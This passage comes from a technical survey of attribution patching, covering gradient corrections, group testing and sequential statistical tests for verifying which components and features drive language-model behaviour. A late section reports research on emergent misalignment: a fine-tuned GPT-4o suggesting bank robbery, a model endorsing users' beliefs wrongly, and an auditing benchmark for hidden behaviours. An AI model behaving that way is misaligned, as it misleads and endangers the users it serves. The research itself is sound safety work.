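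On the factual tasks, the correction barely helped, and curvature may not be the main problem. The multi-step correction and integrated gradients should both approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. In Gemma-2-2B, however, their errors relative to the exact patches are large and nearly equal, at 40.66 and 40.57 percent. In Pythia-410M, the error of integrated gradients rose from 17.26 percent with ten points to 18.47 percent with 35. An error that doesn't shrink with more points is unlikely to come from curvature. Some of it may come from a mismatch between the edit that the estimates describe and the patch used to measure the effect.

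A better estimate matters most for components near the cutoff of a shortlist. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated names, had an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. The gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. A shortlist of 20 heads chosen by the plain gradient included 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects, and the corrected shortlist included all 20. The full ranking's agreement with the exact ranking (Kendall's tau) hardly changed, from 0.568 before the correction to 0.567 after.

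Zhang and Wang also argue that earlier repairs addressed the wrong nonlinearity. They measured how much the whole network's response curves as a neuron changes, and compared this with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based only on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 percent, far worse than no correction.

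In a matched test on Pythia-410M, the typical error for attention heads was 4.4 percent with the plain gradient, 2.9 percent with the repairs from Kramár and colleagues, and 1.0 percent with the Hessian correction. For MLP neurons, the errors were 35.2, 33.8 and 11.7 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the repairs, because Zhang and Wang had to rebuild them from their description. They also patched the outputs of attention heads, whereas the repair for saturation applies to keys and queries.

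### Detecting an unreliable estimate

The size of the curvature term compared with the gradient term gives a warning that an estimate may be wrong. Zhang and Wang call this ratio the reliability score, although a high value means low reliability:

R = |½ δ · (Hδ)| / |δ · ∇F|

For the sigmoid moving from 6 to 0, R is about 3, far above the suggested thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3. R therefore correctly flags the estimate, even though the one-step correction does little to fix it. For the move from 0 to 6, R is zero because the sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint, so R fails to flag an estimate that is three times too large.

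The researchers tested whether the score could identify estimates that were off by more than half, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of the components and caught 89 percent of the bad estimates, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about one in six of all the estimates was bad. The score did much better when the researchers set aside either the quarter of components with the smallest edits or the quarter with the smallest effects. In either case, it ranked a bad estimate above a good one more than 97 percent of the time.

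They recommend correcting only the flagged components. On the name task in GPT-2, doing this with a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 percent of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28 percent of the computation. With a threshold of 0.3, the improvement was much smaller. In three other models, correcting the flagged components, which were between 7 and 19 percent of the total, lowered the median error by 10 to 30 percent.

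The 28 percent figure apparently leaves out the compute needed to calculate the score, R. R contains the same Hessian-vector product as the correction, so once R has been calculated for every component, every estimate can be corrected with one addition. The score is more useful for deciding which components should get the multi-step correction or an exact patch.

### Results for autoencoder features

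Zhang and Wang report a test on learned features in an appendix to *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They used autoencoders with 24,576 features at two layers of GPT-2 Small, with 50 prompts from the name task. They compared the estimates with exact patches for about 2,500 features per layer that had a measurable effect.

| Layer | Correlation of gradient estimate with exact effect | Average error, gradient | Average error, corrected |
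|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 |
| 9 | 0.9996 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 |

The correction removed more than 80 percent of the error, but the error was already very small. This is probably because one feature is usually a small part of the activation vector, and the gradient estimate is most accurate for small edits. Changing an attention head's whole output is a much larger edit.

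This result supports ranking features by attribution, but it comes from one task in a small model, and a few features with large effects can dominate a correlation. The agreement was weaker in the case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet. The plain gradient may be accurate enough to estimate the effect of ablating one ordinary feature at a time, but a multi-step method is worth considering for steering far beyond a feature's normal activation.

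### Metrics with no slope at the start

As Syed and colleagues pointed out, the gradient is no help when the metric is the KL divergence between the original output distribution p and the edited distribution q, because the unedited run is at its minimum:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

Because the slope is zero at the start, the first term of the Taylor expansion that can be nonzero is quadratic. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If an edit moves them to 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.005. Moving them to 0.6 and 0.4 doubles the change in probability but quadruples the divergence, to about 0.020.

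Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses this quadratic term to predict the effect of an edit δ to the activations:

KL ≈ ½ δ · (Gδ)

G is the Fisher information matrix, carried back from the output to the layer of the edit. The predicted divergence is half the variance of the first-order changes that the edit causes in the tokens' logits, with each token weighted by the model's probability for it. If an edit raises all the logits equally, this variance is zero and the output probabilities don't change.

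Picozzi tested the prediction on an autoencoder for the middle layer of Pythia-410M, using one set of texts to select 71 features and a separate set to test them. In the second set, 57 of the features were active, which gave 303 cases of a feature active in a context. For each case, Picozzi set the feature to zero and measured the divergence over the whole vocabulary. This divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher prediction and 0.896 with the feature's activation.

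Activation correlated better with KL divergence than with the other metrics. It enters the formula directly, so doubling a feature's activation doubles the ablation edit and quadruples the predicted divergence. The divergence also includes changes in the probability of every token. A feature for punctuation may change the output a great deal without affecting the choice between "Sacramento" and "Albany", so a high correlation with KL doesn't make activation a good guide to a feature's effect on a particular answer.

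Picozzi compared attribution with a ratio that divides an edit's squared first-order effect on chosen tokens by its Fisher cost. The ratio was better at predicting what share of the total change in probability would fall on the chosen tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.935 versus 0.506 for attribution. Attribution was much better at predicting the size of the effect on those tokens, at 0.987 versus 0.525. The ratio could be used to change one behaviour while disturbing little else, but attribution is better for finding the features that contribute most to an answer.

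The Fisher prediction doesn't always save computation. Calculating how the logits respond to one feature's edit takes about as much work as running the ablation. The prediction can save work if we calculate once how the logits of the most likely tokens respond to changes at the layer, because each feature then needs only a few hundred dot products. Picozzi describes a version that uses the 512 most likely tokens in some analyses, which requires 512 backward passes. The autoencoder in this test activates 32 features per token, so ablating them all takes only 32 forward passes. The prediction would be more useful for testing thousands of possible steering directions, although it becomes less accurate as the edits grow.

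### Accurate effects and faithful circuits

All these corrections are meant to predict the effect of changing a single component, but researchers often use the estimates to choose a set of components that reproduces a behaviour when everything outside the set is ablated. Accurate predictions of single effects don't guarantee a good set. For the two redundant features, u and v, ablating either one alone has zero effect, so a circuit chosen by exact single effects would leave out both, and the behaviour would disappear. Integrated gradients with both features moving together gives each a score of one half. Those scores are wrong for the single ablations, but choosing by them includes both features in the circuit.

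The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) measures the quality of whole circuits. It ranks the connections between attention heads and MLPs by the scores a method gives them, builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking, and calculates the faithfulness of each. It reports two measures: CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, and CMD, the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, where lower is better. A circuit that leaves out components which oppose the right answer can outperform the full model and so have a faithfulness above 1. This improves CPR but worsens CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the full model.

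Arora and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in Llama 3.1. The average CMD was 0.08 for plain attribution patching, 0.10 for integrated gradients along the input path, 0.16 for integrated gradients along the activations, and 0.74 for random scores. Relevance patching also averaged 0.08, but they reported only its best-performing variant. More gradient evaluations give more accurate estimates of single effects, but they didn't produce better circuits on this measure.

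Zhang and Wang report that the multi-step Hessian correction beat both plain attribution and integrated gradients on both measures in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was the name task in Gemma-2-2B, where plain attribution had the best CMD, at 0.0445 compared with 0.0544 for the correction, and integrated gradients had by far the best CPR. In the same model, the correction had cut the error on the most important heads from 16.53 to 6.58 percent.

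A method designed to produce faithful circuits can also be less accurate at estimating the effects of single components. GIM, one such method, changes how gradients pass through the softmax to counter the effects of self-repair. When Zhang and Wang tested it on single attention heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution on nearly every task. On the name task in GPT-2, its error was 54.71 percent, compared with 18.07 percent for the plain gradient. They concede that this doesn't count against GIM for its intended purpose.

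A circuit that scores well on one set of prompts can also change when the prompts change. *Beyond Patching* cites earlier findings that the choice of contrasting prompt changes which components a method recovers, that circuits found with one sentence template don't always work on paraphrases, and that different contrasts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 study by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, which found that circuits from integrated gradients also vary with the method's settings. A better approximation can't remove the dependence on prompts, because the results of exact patching also depend on them.

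*Beyond Patching* proposes a method that needs no contrasting prompts. It collects the gradients of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, averages them over paraphrases of each prompt, and finds directions that the averages share. An attention head or MLP matrix ranks high if the gradients in its layer point in consistent directions across prompts and it accounts for a large part of the shared directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as those from attribution patching, or better. But these gradients describe how the loss would respond to a change in the weights, which is a different intervention from ablating a component. The method also ranks whole heads and weight matrices instead of features.

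## Choosing which features to test directly

Gradient estimates take seconds, while exact tests of a whole dictionary can take weeks, so researchers usually rank every feature with a proxy, such as a gradient estimate, and intervene only on the top-ranked ones. This method can miss an important feature if the proxy ranks it too low.

### Ranking first, then verifying

Kramár and colleagues call the second step verification. They patch one component at a time, from the largest estimate to the smallest, ignoring sign. Patching an overrated component wastes one test, but an underrated one never gets patched, and the results don't show that it's missing. On the name task in GPT-2, a researcher who patched the 20 attention heads ranked highest by gradient would measure all 20 correctly but unknowingly miss the head with the seventh-largest effect.

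To compare proxies, Kramár and colleagues count the forward passes it takes to verify all K of the components with the largest true effects:

cost(K) = cost of the estimates + position of the last of the K components in the proxy's ranking

Suppose a gradient method ranks the components with the three largest effects 1st, 2nd and 40th. The estimates take about as much computation as four forward passes, and testing the top 40 components takes another 40, so finding all three (K = 3) takes about 44. A perfect ranking would need 3 passes, and testing 30,000 components in random order would need about 22,500 on average. Calculating the gradient method's total requires already knowing the exact effects, so the total is useful for choosing a proxy but not for deciding when to stop testing.

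The comparison covered attention components and neurons in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching clearly beat every method that didn't use gradients, and the corrected version improved on it. Both were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text snippets than on pairs chosen for a clean contrast. Because one badly underrated component can account for most of the compute needed to find all the top components, the researchers also measured the compute needed to find 90 percent of them. This showed that only a small minority of the top components in Pythia-12B were still false negatives under the corrected method.

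### Testing components in groups

A researcher can also look for large effects without a proxy by intervening on many components in one run. Kramár and colleagues do this with random subsets. Each run patches a set that includes every component with probability p, independently of the others. The estimate for component i is a difference of means:

estimate_i = average effect of the sets that contain i − average effect of the sets that don't

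Suppose ablating three features separately lowers the metric by 3, 1 and 0, and p is one half. Sets that contain the first feature lower the metric by 3.5 on average, and sets without it by 0.5. The difference is 3, which is the first feature's own effect. The same runs also provide estimates of the other two features' effects.

The other components in each set add noise to each estimate. If effects add up exactly, the standard error after m runs on one prompt is about √(S/m), where S is the sum of the squared effects of all the other components. If 100 features each have an effect of 1 and the rest have none, 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.1 for every feature, however large the dictionary is. Among 2 million estimates, about one would be off by 0.5 or more by chance, so an effect of 1 would still stand out.

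The blocks method divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group once, and then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects one by one. If 100 of 30,000 features matter, blocks of 20 require 1,500 runs for the groups and at most 2,000 for the members of groups with an important feature, for a total of at most 3,500. Blocks of 2 would take about 15,200 runs, mostly to test the groups, and blocks of 200 would take nearly as many, mostly to test their members. The hierarchical method avoids choosing one size by splitting large groups into smaller ones. If each group splits in two, finding a single important feature among 30,000 takes about 30 runs.

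All these methods assume that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. Testing a block can also miss two large effects with opposite signs, because they cancel. Kramár and colleagues calculate the error for random subsets in a simple model where each pair of components has an interaction, the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In this model, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others.

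For example, ablating either of the two redundant features from the previous section changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the metric by 1, so their interaction is −1. With p at one half, the difference of means for each feature is −0.5. This is a wrong estimate of the single effect, which is zero, but it shows that the feature matters in combination, which no number of single ablations would show. With p at 0.01, the estimate is −0.01, which is closer to the single effect but nearly useless for finding the pair. Interactions may also be a problem for ordinary patching. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) warn of hidden interaction effects in the usual practice of scoring components individually.

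Testing components in groups found large effects with fewer runs than testing them one at a time, but gradients worked better. Kramár and colleagues recommend group tests mainly for large components, such as whole layers, where gradients are less reliable and there are too many layers and token positions to patch separately. They suggest testing blocks for a single pair of prompts and random subsets for many pairs, because each random subset can be tested on a different pair, while blocks have to be tested again on every pair.

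### A limit on what the shortlist missed

Random subsets are also useful after a gradient ranking, for checking the components that it left out. Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 components with the highest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ, using

t = (θ − |difference of means|) / standard error

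A large t means an effect as big as θ would be hard to reconcile with the data. The researchers then find the smallest θ they can reject for every remaining component. If one component has a difference of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, its upper limit at 99 percent confidence is about 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.043. If the highest limit among these components is 0.06, the researchers can say with 99 percent confidence that none of them has an effect above 0.06.

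These tests don't need the stricter threshold that running thousands of tests usually requires. If some component did have an effect above 0.06, the claim would be accepted only if that component passed its own test, and the chance of that is at most 1 percent.

In one example, the limit approached the size of the largest effect that the gradient ranking had missed fairly early. In another, which averaged over many prompts and where the ranking had missed no large effect, the limit kept falling with more runs. The check on many prompts also took far fewer runs than verifying 1,024 components on every pair.

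The limit depends on effects being additive and roughly normally distributed. If a component's interactions offset its own effect, its difference of means will be small and the limit will be too low. The limit also applies only to average effects. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that mattered for only one name in the name task, and averaging over all names made them look unimportant.

### Using exact tests to correct the other estimates

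Each exact test gives a component's true effect and also shows how far off its gradient estimate was. Verification uses only the true effect. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also use the error, to adjust the estimates for components that they don't test. Their method, Guided-AP, gives every component the value

measured effect, if tested; gradient estimate + c, if not

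where c is a correction learned from the tests.

The correction c can work on a single prompt because the errors of many components have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues allow 256 exact tests per layer. They sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and test eight from each group, which gives a pilot sample of 64. The correction c is the median error in this sample. They use the other 192 tests on the remaining components with the largest estimates.

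The researchers use the median because a few very large errors would inflate the mean. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.9, the mean is 0.20, which is far from all of them, so the median of 0.03 is a better estimate for most components. The pilot sample also has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error of the components with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the total error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled in two of them.

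They tested the method on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer, using 100 prompts for each of three tasks. They mainly compared it with verification alone, which uses the same running time entirely for exact tests of the components with the largest estimates. The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of the summed size of all effects. The last column shows how long verification alone needed to reduce that error to 1 percent.

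| Task | Reduction in average error at equal runtime | Remaining error | Seconds per layer | Seconds for verification alone to reach 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 17.4% | 0.94% | 2.08 | 16.37 |
| Facts | 26.2% | 1.20% | 1.30 | 21.84 |
| Verb agreement | 19.9% | 0.71% | 1.25 | 0.43 |

On the name task, Guided-AP reached the 1 percent target about eight times faster. On verb agreement, verification alone reached the target sooner, with 32 tests. Guided-AP missed the target on facts. Guided-AP also reduced the error by 14 to 18 percent in Qwen3-32B, where 256 tests cover only 1 percent of a layer's neurons.

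The correction helps less if someone only wants a shortlist, because it mainly improves the many small estimates lower in the ranking. The plain gradient's error was only 1.4 to 1.8 percent on a subset of the prompts, and both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

Zhang and colleagues can learn a separate correction for each component when they have many prompts for the same task. They ran 1,600 exact tests across 50 prompts, calculated the gradient estimate's average error for each attention head they tested, and added that error to the head's average gradient estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75 to 79 percent in two Qwen models, even though the tests covered only 13 to 18 percent of the heads. In the settings where the correction helps, they estimate that it takes about 500 to 2,700 prompts to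 save as much computation as its calibration used.

In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same procedure raised the error on the name task by 52 percent, probably because it tested the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. A given head was therefore tested mostly on prompts where its estimate was high. Suppose a head's error is 0.4 on the one prompt in ten where its estimate is high, and −0.05 on the others. Its true average error is −0.005, but the correction adds 0.4. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large.

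Zhang and colleagues leave sparse features to future work. With zero ablation, a correction would have to be limited to active features, because inactive features have an effect of exactly zero and the gradient estimate for them is already zero. The correction may also help little, since the gradient estimates for autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the exact effects.

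### Stopping when there is enough evidence

Verifying a feature on many prompts raises the question of how many are enough. A researcher who watches the running average and stops when it looks convincing will tend to stop at a lucky moment, and ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard formula (Hoeffding's bound) gives the number of runs needed for a margin of error ε with error probability δ as

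n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence takes 738 runs, and the guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes that number in advance.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with 95 percent probability. The researcher can then check after every run and stop at any time. A simple version widens Hoeffding's bound to allow for the repeated checks. A more efficient one treats each possible average m as a claim to bet against. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and after n runs with scores B_t has

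K_n(m) = Π_t (1 + λ_t (B_t − m))

where λ_t is a stake chosen before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore reject any m against which the capital has reached 20.

Suppose patching a circuit restores 97 percent of the model's normal behaviour on every prompt, and we want to reject the claim that the average is only 90 percent. With a stake of 0.5, the capital grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 1.035 per run and passes 20 after about 87 runs. Asiaee ran a test of this kind on a 13-head circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small. The average recovery was 97.2 percent, and it took 102 runs to establish that it was at least 90 percent. The simpler version needed 1,875. Steady scores make this reduction possible, and a component whose effect varies a lot between prompts would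 need more runs.

The same framework lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, perhaps using gradients to choose them, as long as the prompts are still drawn at random. If a kind of intervention is sampled twice as often as in the original mix, each of its results counts half, so the average still describes that mix. This approach helped to find failures, but it didn't always reduce the number of runs. In one test on a small image classifier, confirming a high score took 131 runs with this approach and 64 without it. The guarantee also covers only the chosen metric, prompts and interventions, and raw logit differences have to be clipped to a fixed range first.

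Testing many features requires stronger evidence for each, because some will look important by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of features. For 2 million features, this raises the capital required from 20 to 40,000,000. In the example above, reaching it takes about 510 runs per feature instead of 87. That increase is modest, but the total for the dictionary is still about a billion runs.

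A less strict aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the features selected. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the common ways of validating features, including intervention, don't control this rate. It proposes using knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each feature with an artificial copy that has similar correlations but no connection to the outcome.

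Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* controls the rate with sequential ablations. Evidence for each feature accumulates much as the bettor's capital does, from pairs of runs with and without the feature. With 89 candidates and a target rate of 5 percent, the selection rule accepts k features together if each has evidence of at least 89/(0.05k). A single feature would need 1,780, but six together need only about 297 each. The rule remains valid even if the features' results are dependent, as they usually are when the features are active on the same prompts.

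On the name task in GPT-2 Small, Khera confirmed 6 of the 89 candidates, and five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs confirmed none on the same data, but the two results are hard to compare directly because knockoffs test for statistical association and ablation tests for an effect. The other 83 candidates may have effects too weak for the test to confirm. In a synthetic task with known answers, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries, but it was more likely to find features with larger effects. Like any form of verification, it cannot assess features outside the candidate list.

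### OpenAI's search for misalignment features

OpenAI's work on "emergent misalignment" is a good case for comparing shortlists because its researchers have searched the same kind of dictionary in several ways. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked this model for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

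To find the features that caused the misalignment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the training that misaligned it, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, less than 0.05 percent of the total. For the most promising, they adjusted the steering strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10 percent, and another model graded the results.

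This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. Steering toward them made the original model misaligned, and steering away from them made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others were related to sarcasm.

The ten features were originally ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. The ranking put the strongest feature near the top, but a shortlist of 100 would have missed six of the ten. Since useful features still appeared in the middle of the list, there may well be more beyond position 1,000.

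The features whose activation changes most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing revisited how to choose features in December 2025. They used a model trained on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of completions, each pair containing one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They ranked the features by the difference in attribution between the two answers and steered with the top 100. For comparison, they steered with the top 100 by difference in activation between the misaligned model and a normal one. The attribution shortlist contained more features that could steer toward or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

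They repeated the comparison with 148 pairs of completions on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, and got the same result. The "provocative" feature described earlier ranked first by attribution in both comparisons. Steering with it also produced both behaviours more strongly than steering with any other feature in either shortlist, raising misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable endorsement by 40 percent.

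This is encouraging for attribution, but the two rankings differ in more than the proxy. The activation ranking compares two models, while the attribution ranking compares good and bad answers from one model, which may pick out features more closely tied to the behaviour. Ranking features by activation on the same pairs of answers would help show whether the proxy or the comparison explains the result. The shortlists also had only 100 features, and the earlier ranks suggest that activation differences need a longer list. Either way, attribution has the practical advantage of not requiring a version of the model from before the problem appeared.

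### What the shortlists could miss

The 2025 shortlist included only features whose activation had increased. In a later post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI researchers steered with the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Turning some of these features back up made misaligned models behave better, and many of the most effective ones concern giving advice or answering questions. The feature with the largest fall, which they call the "assistant persona", had the strongest effect of any they tried. Steering with it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent.

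Even a longer version of the original shortlist couldn't have included this feature. The original test might also have missed such features, because turning many of them down did little to make the normal model misaligned. A search that tests only whether a feature can produce a behaviour may miss features whose absence allows that behaviour.

The attribution shortlist could in principle have included protective features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare each feature's activity with its average over a large set of prompts, so a protective feature gets a positive score if its activity falls below that average and this makes the bad answer more likely. But if the feature is seldom active in those prompts, its average will be near zero, and even a weakened assistant feature may be above it.

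The attribution shortlist can also miss features because of how the researchers calculate the score. They average it over the prompt tokens, so a feature that is active only while the model writes its answer is missed. Like any gradient estimate, the score can also miss features that feed into saturated attention or that matter only in combination. Averaging over 35 or 148 pairs favours features that contribute a little to most bad answers over features that cause a few of them.

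Steering a random sample of the remaining features would be a useful but weak check. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen features had a strong effect, the researchers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of features do. In a dictionary of 2.1 million, more than 6,000 could still have strong effects. Testing random groups of features would cover more of the dictionary, but steering with many features at once would probably make the text incoherent.

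Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively easy one. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, could readily produce it and had a model that could grade it, and the additional training had been brief. When they ranked features by activation changes on the training data alone, without the test prompts, the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But the steering step needs a known behaviour to measure, so researchers auditing a model for unknown problems may have a shortlist of features and no obvious way to verify it.

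*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing models with hidden behaviours, includes a tool that selects features by their activation and labels, without measuring their effects. It runs the model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 most active features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards features whose labels concern syntax or other low-level matters, along with token positions where the active features don't form a coherent group. An AI agent uses the remaining features to investigate the model. In the Claude 3 Sonnet example about Kobe Bryant, a cutoff of 50 for the whole prompt would have excluded three of the five features that mattered most. Keeping 50 at every token retains more features, but removing the low-level ones could also discard some that strongly affect the output.
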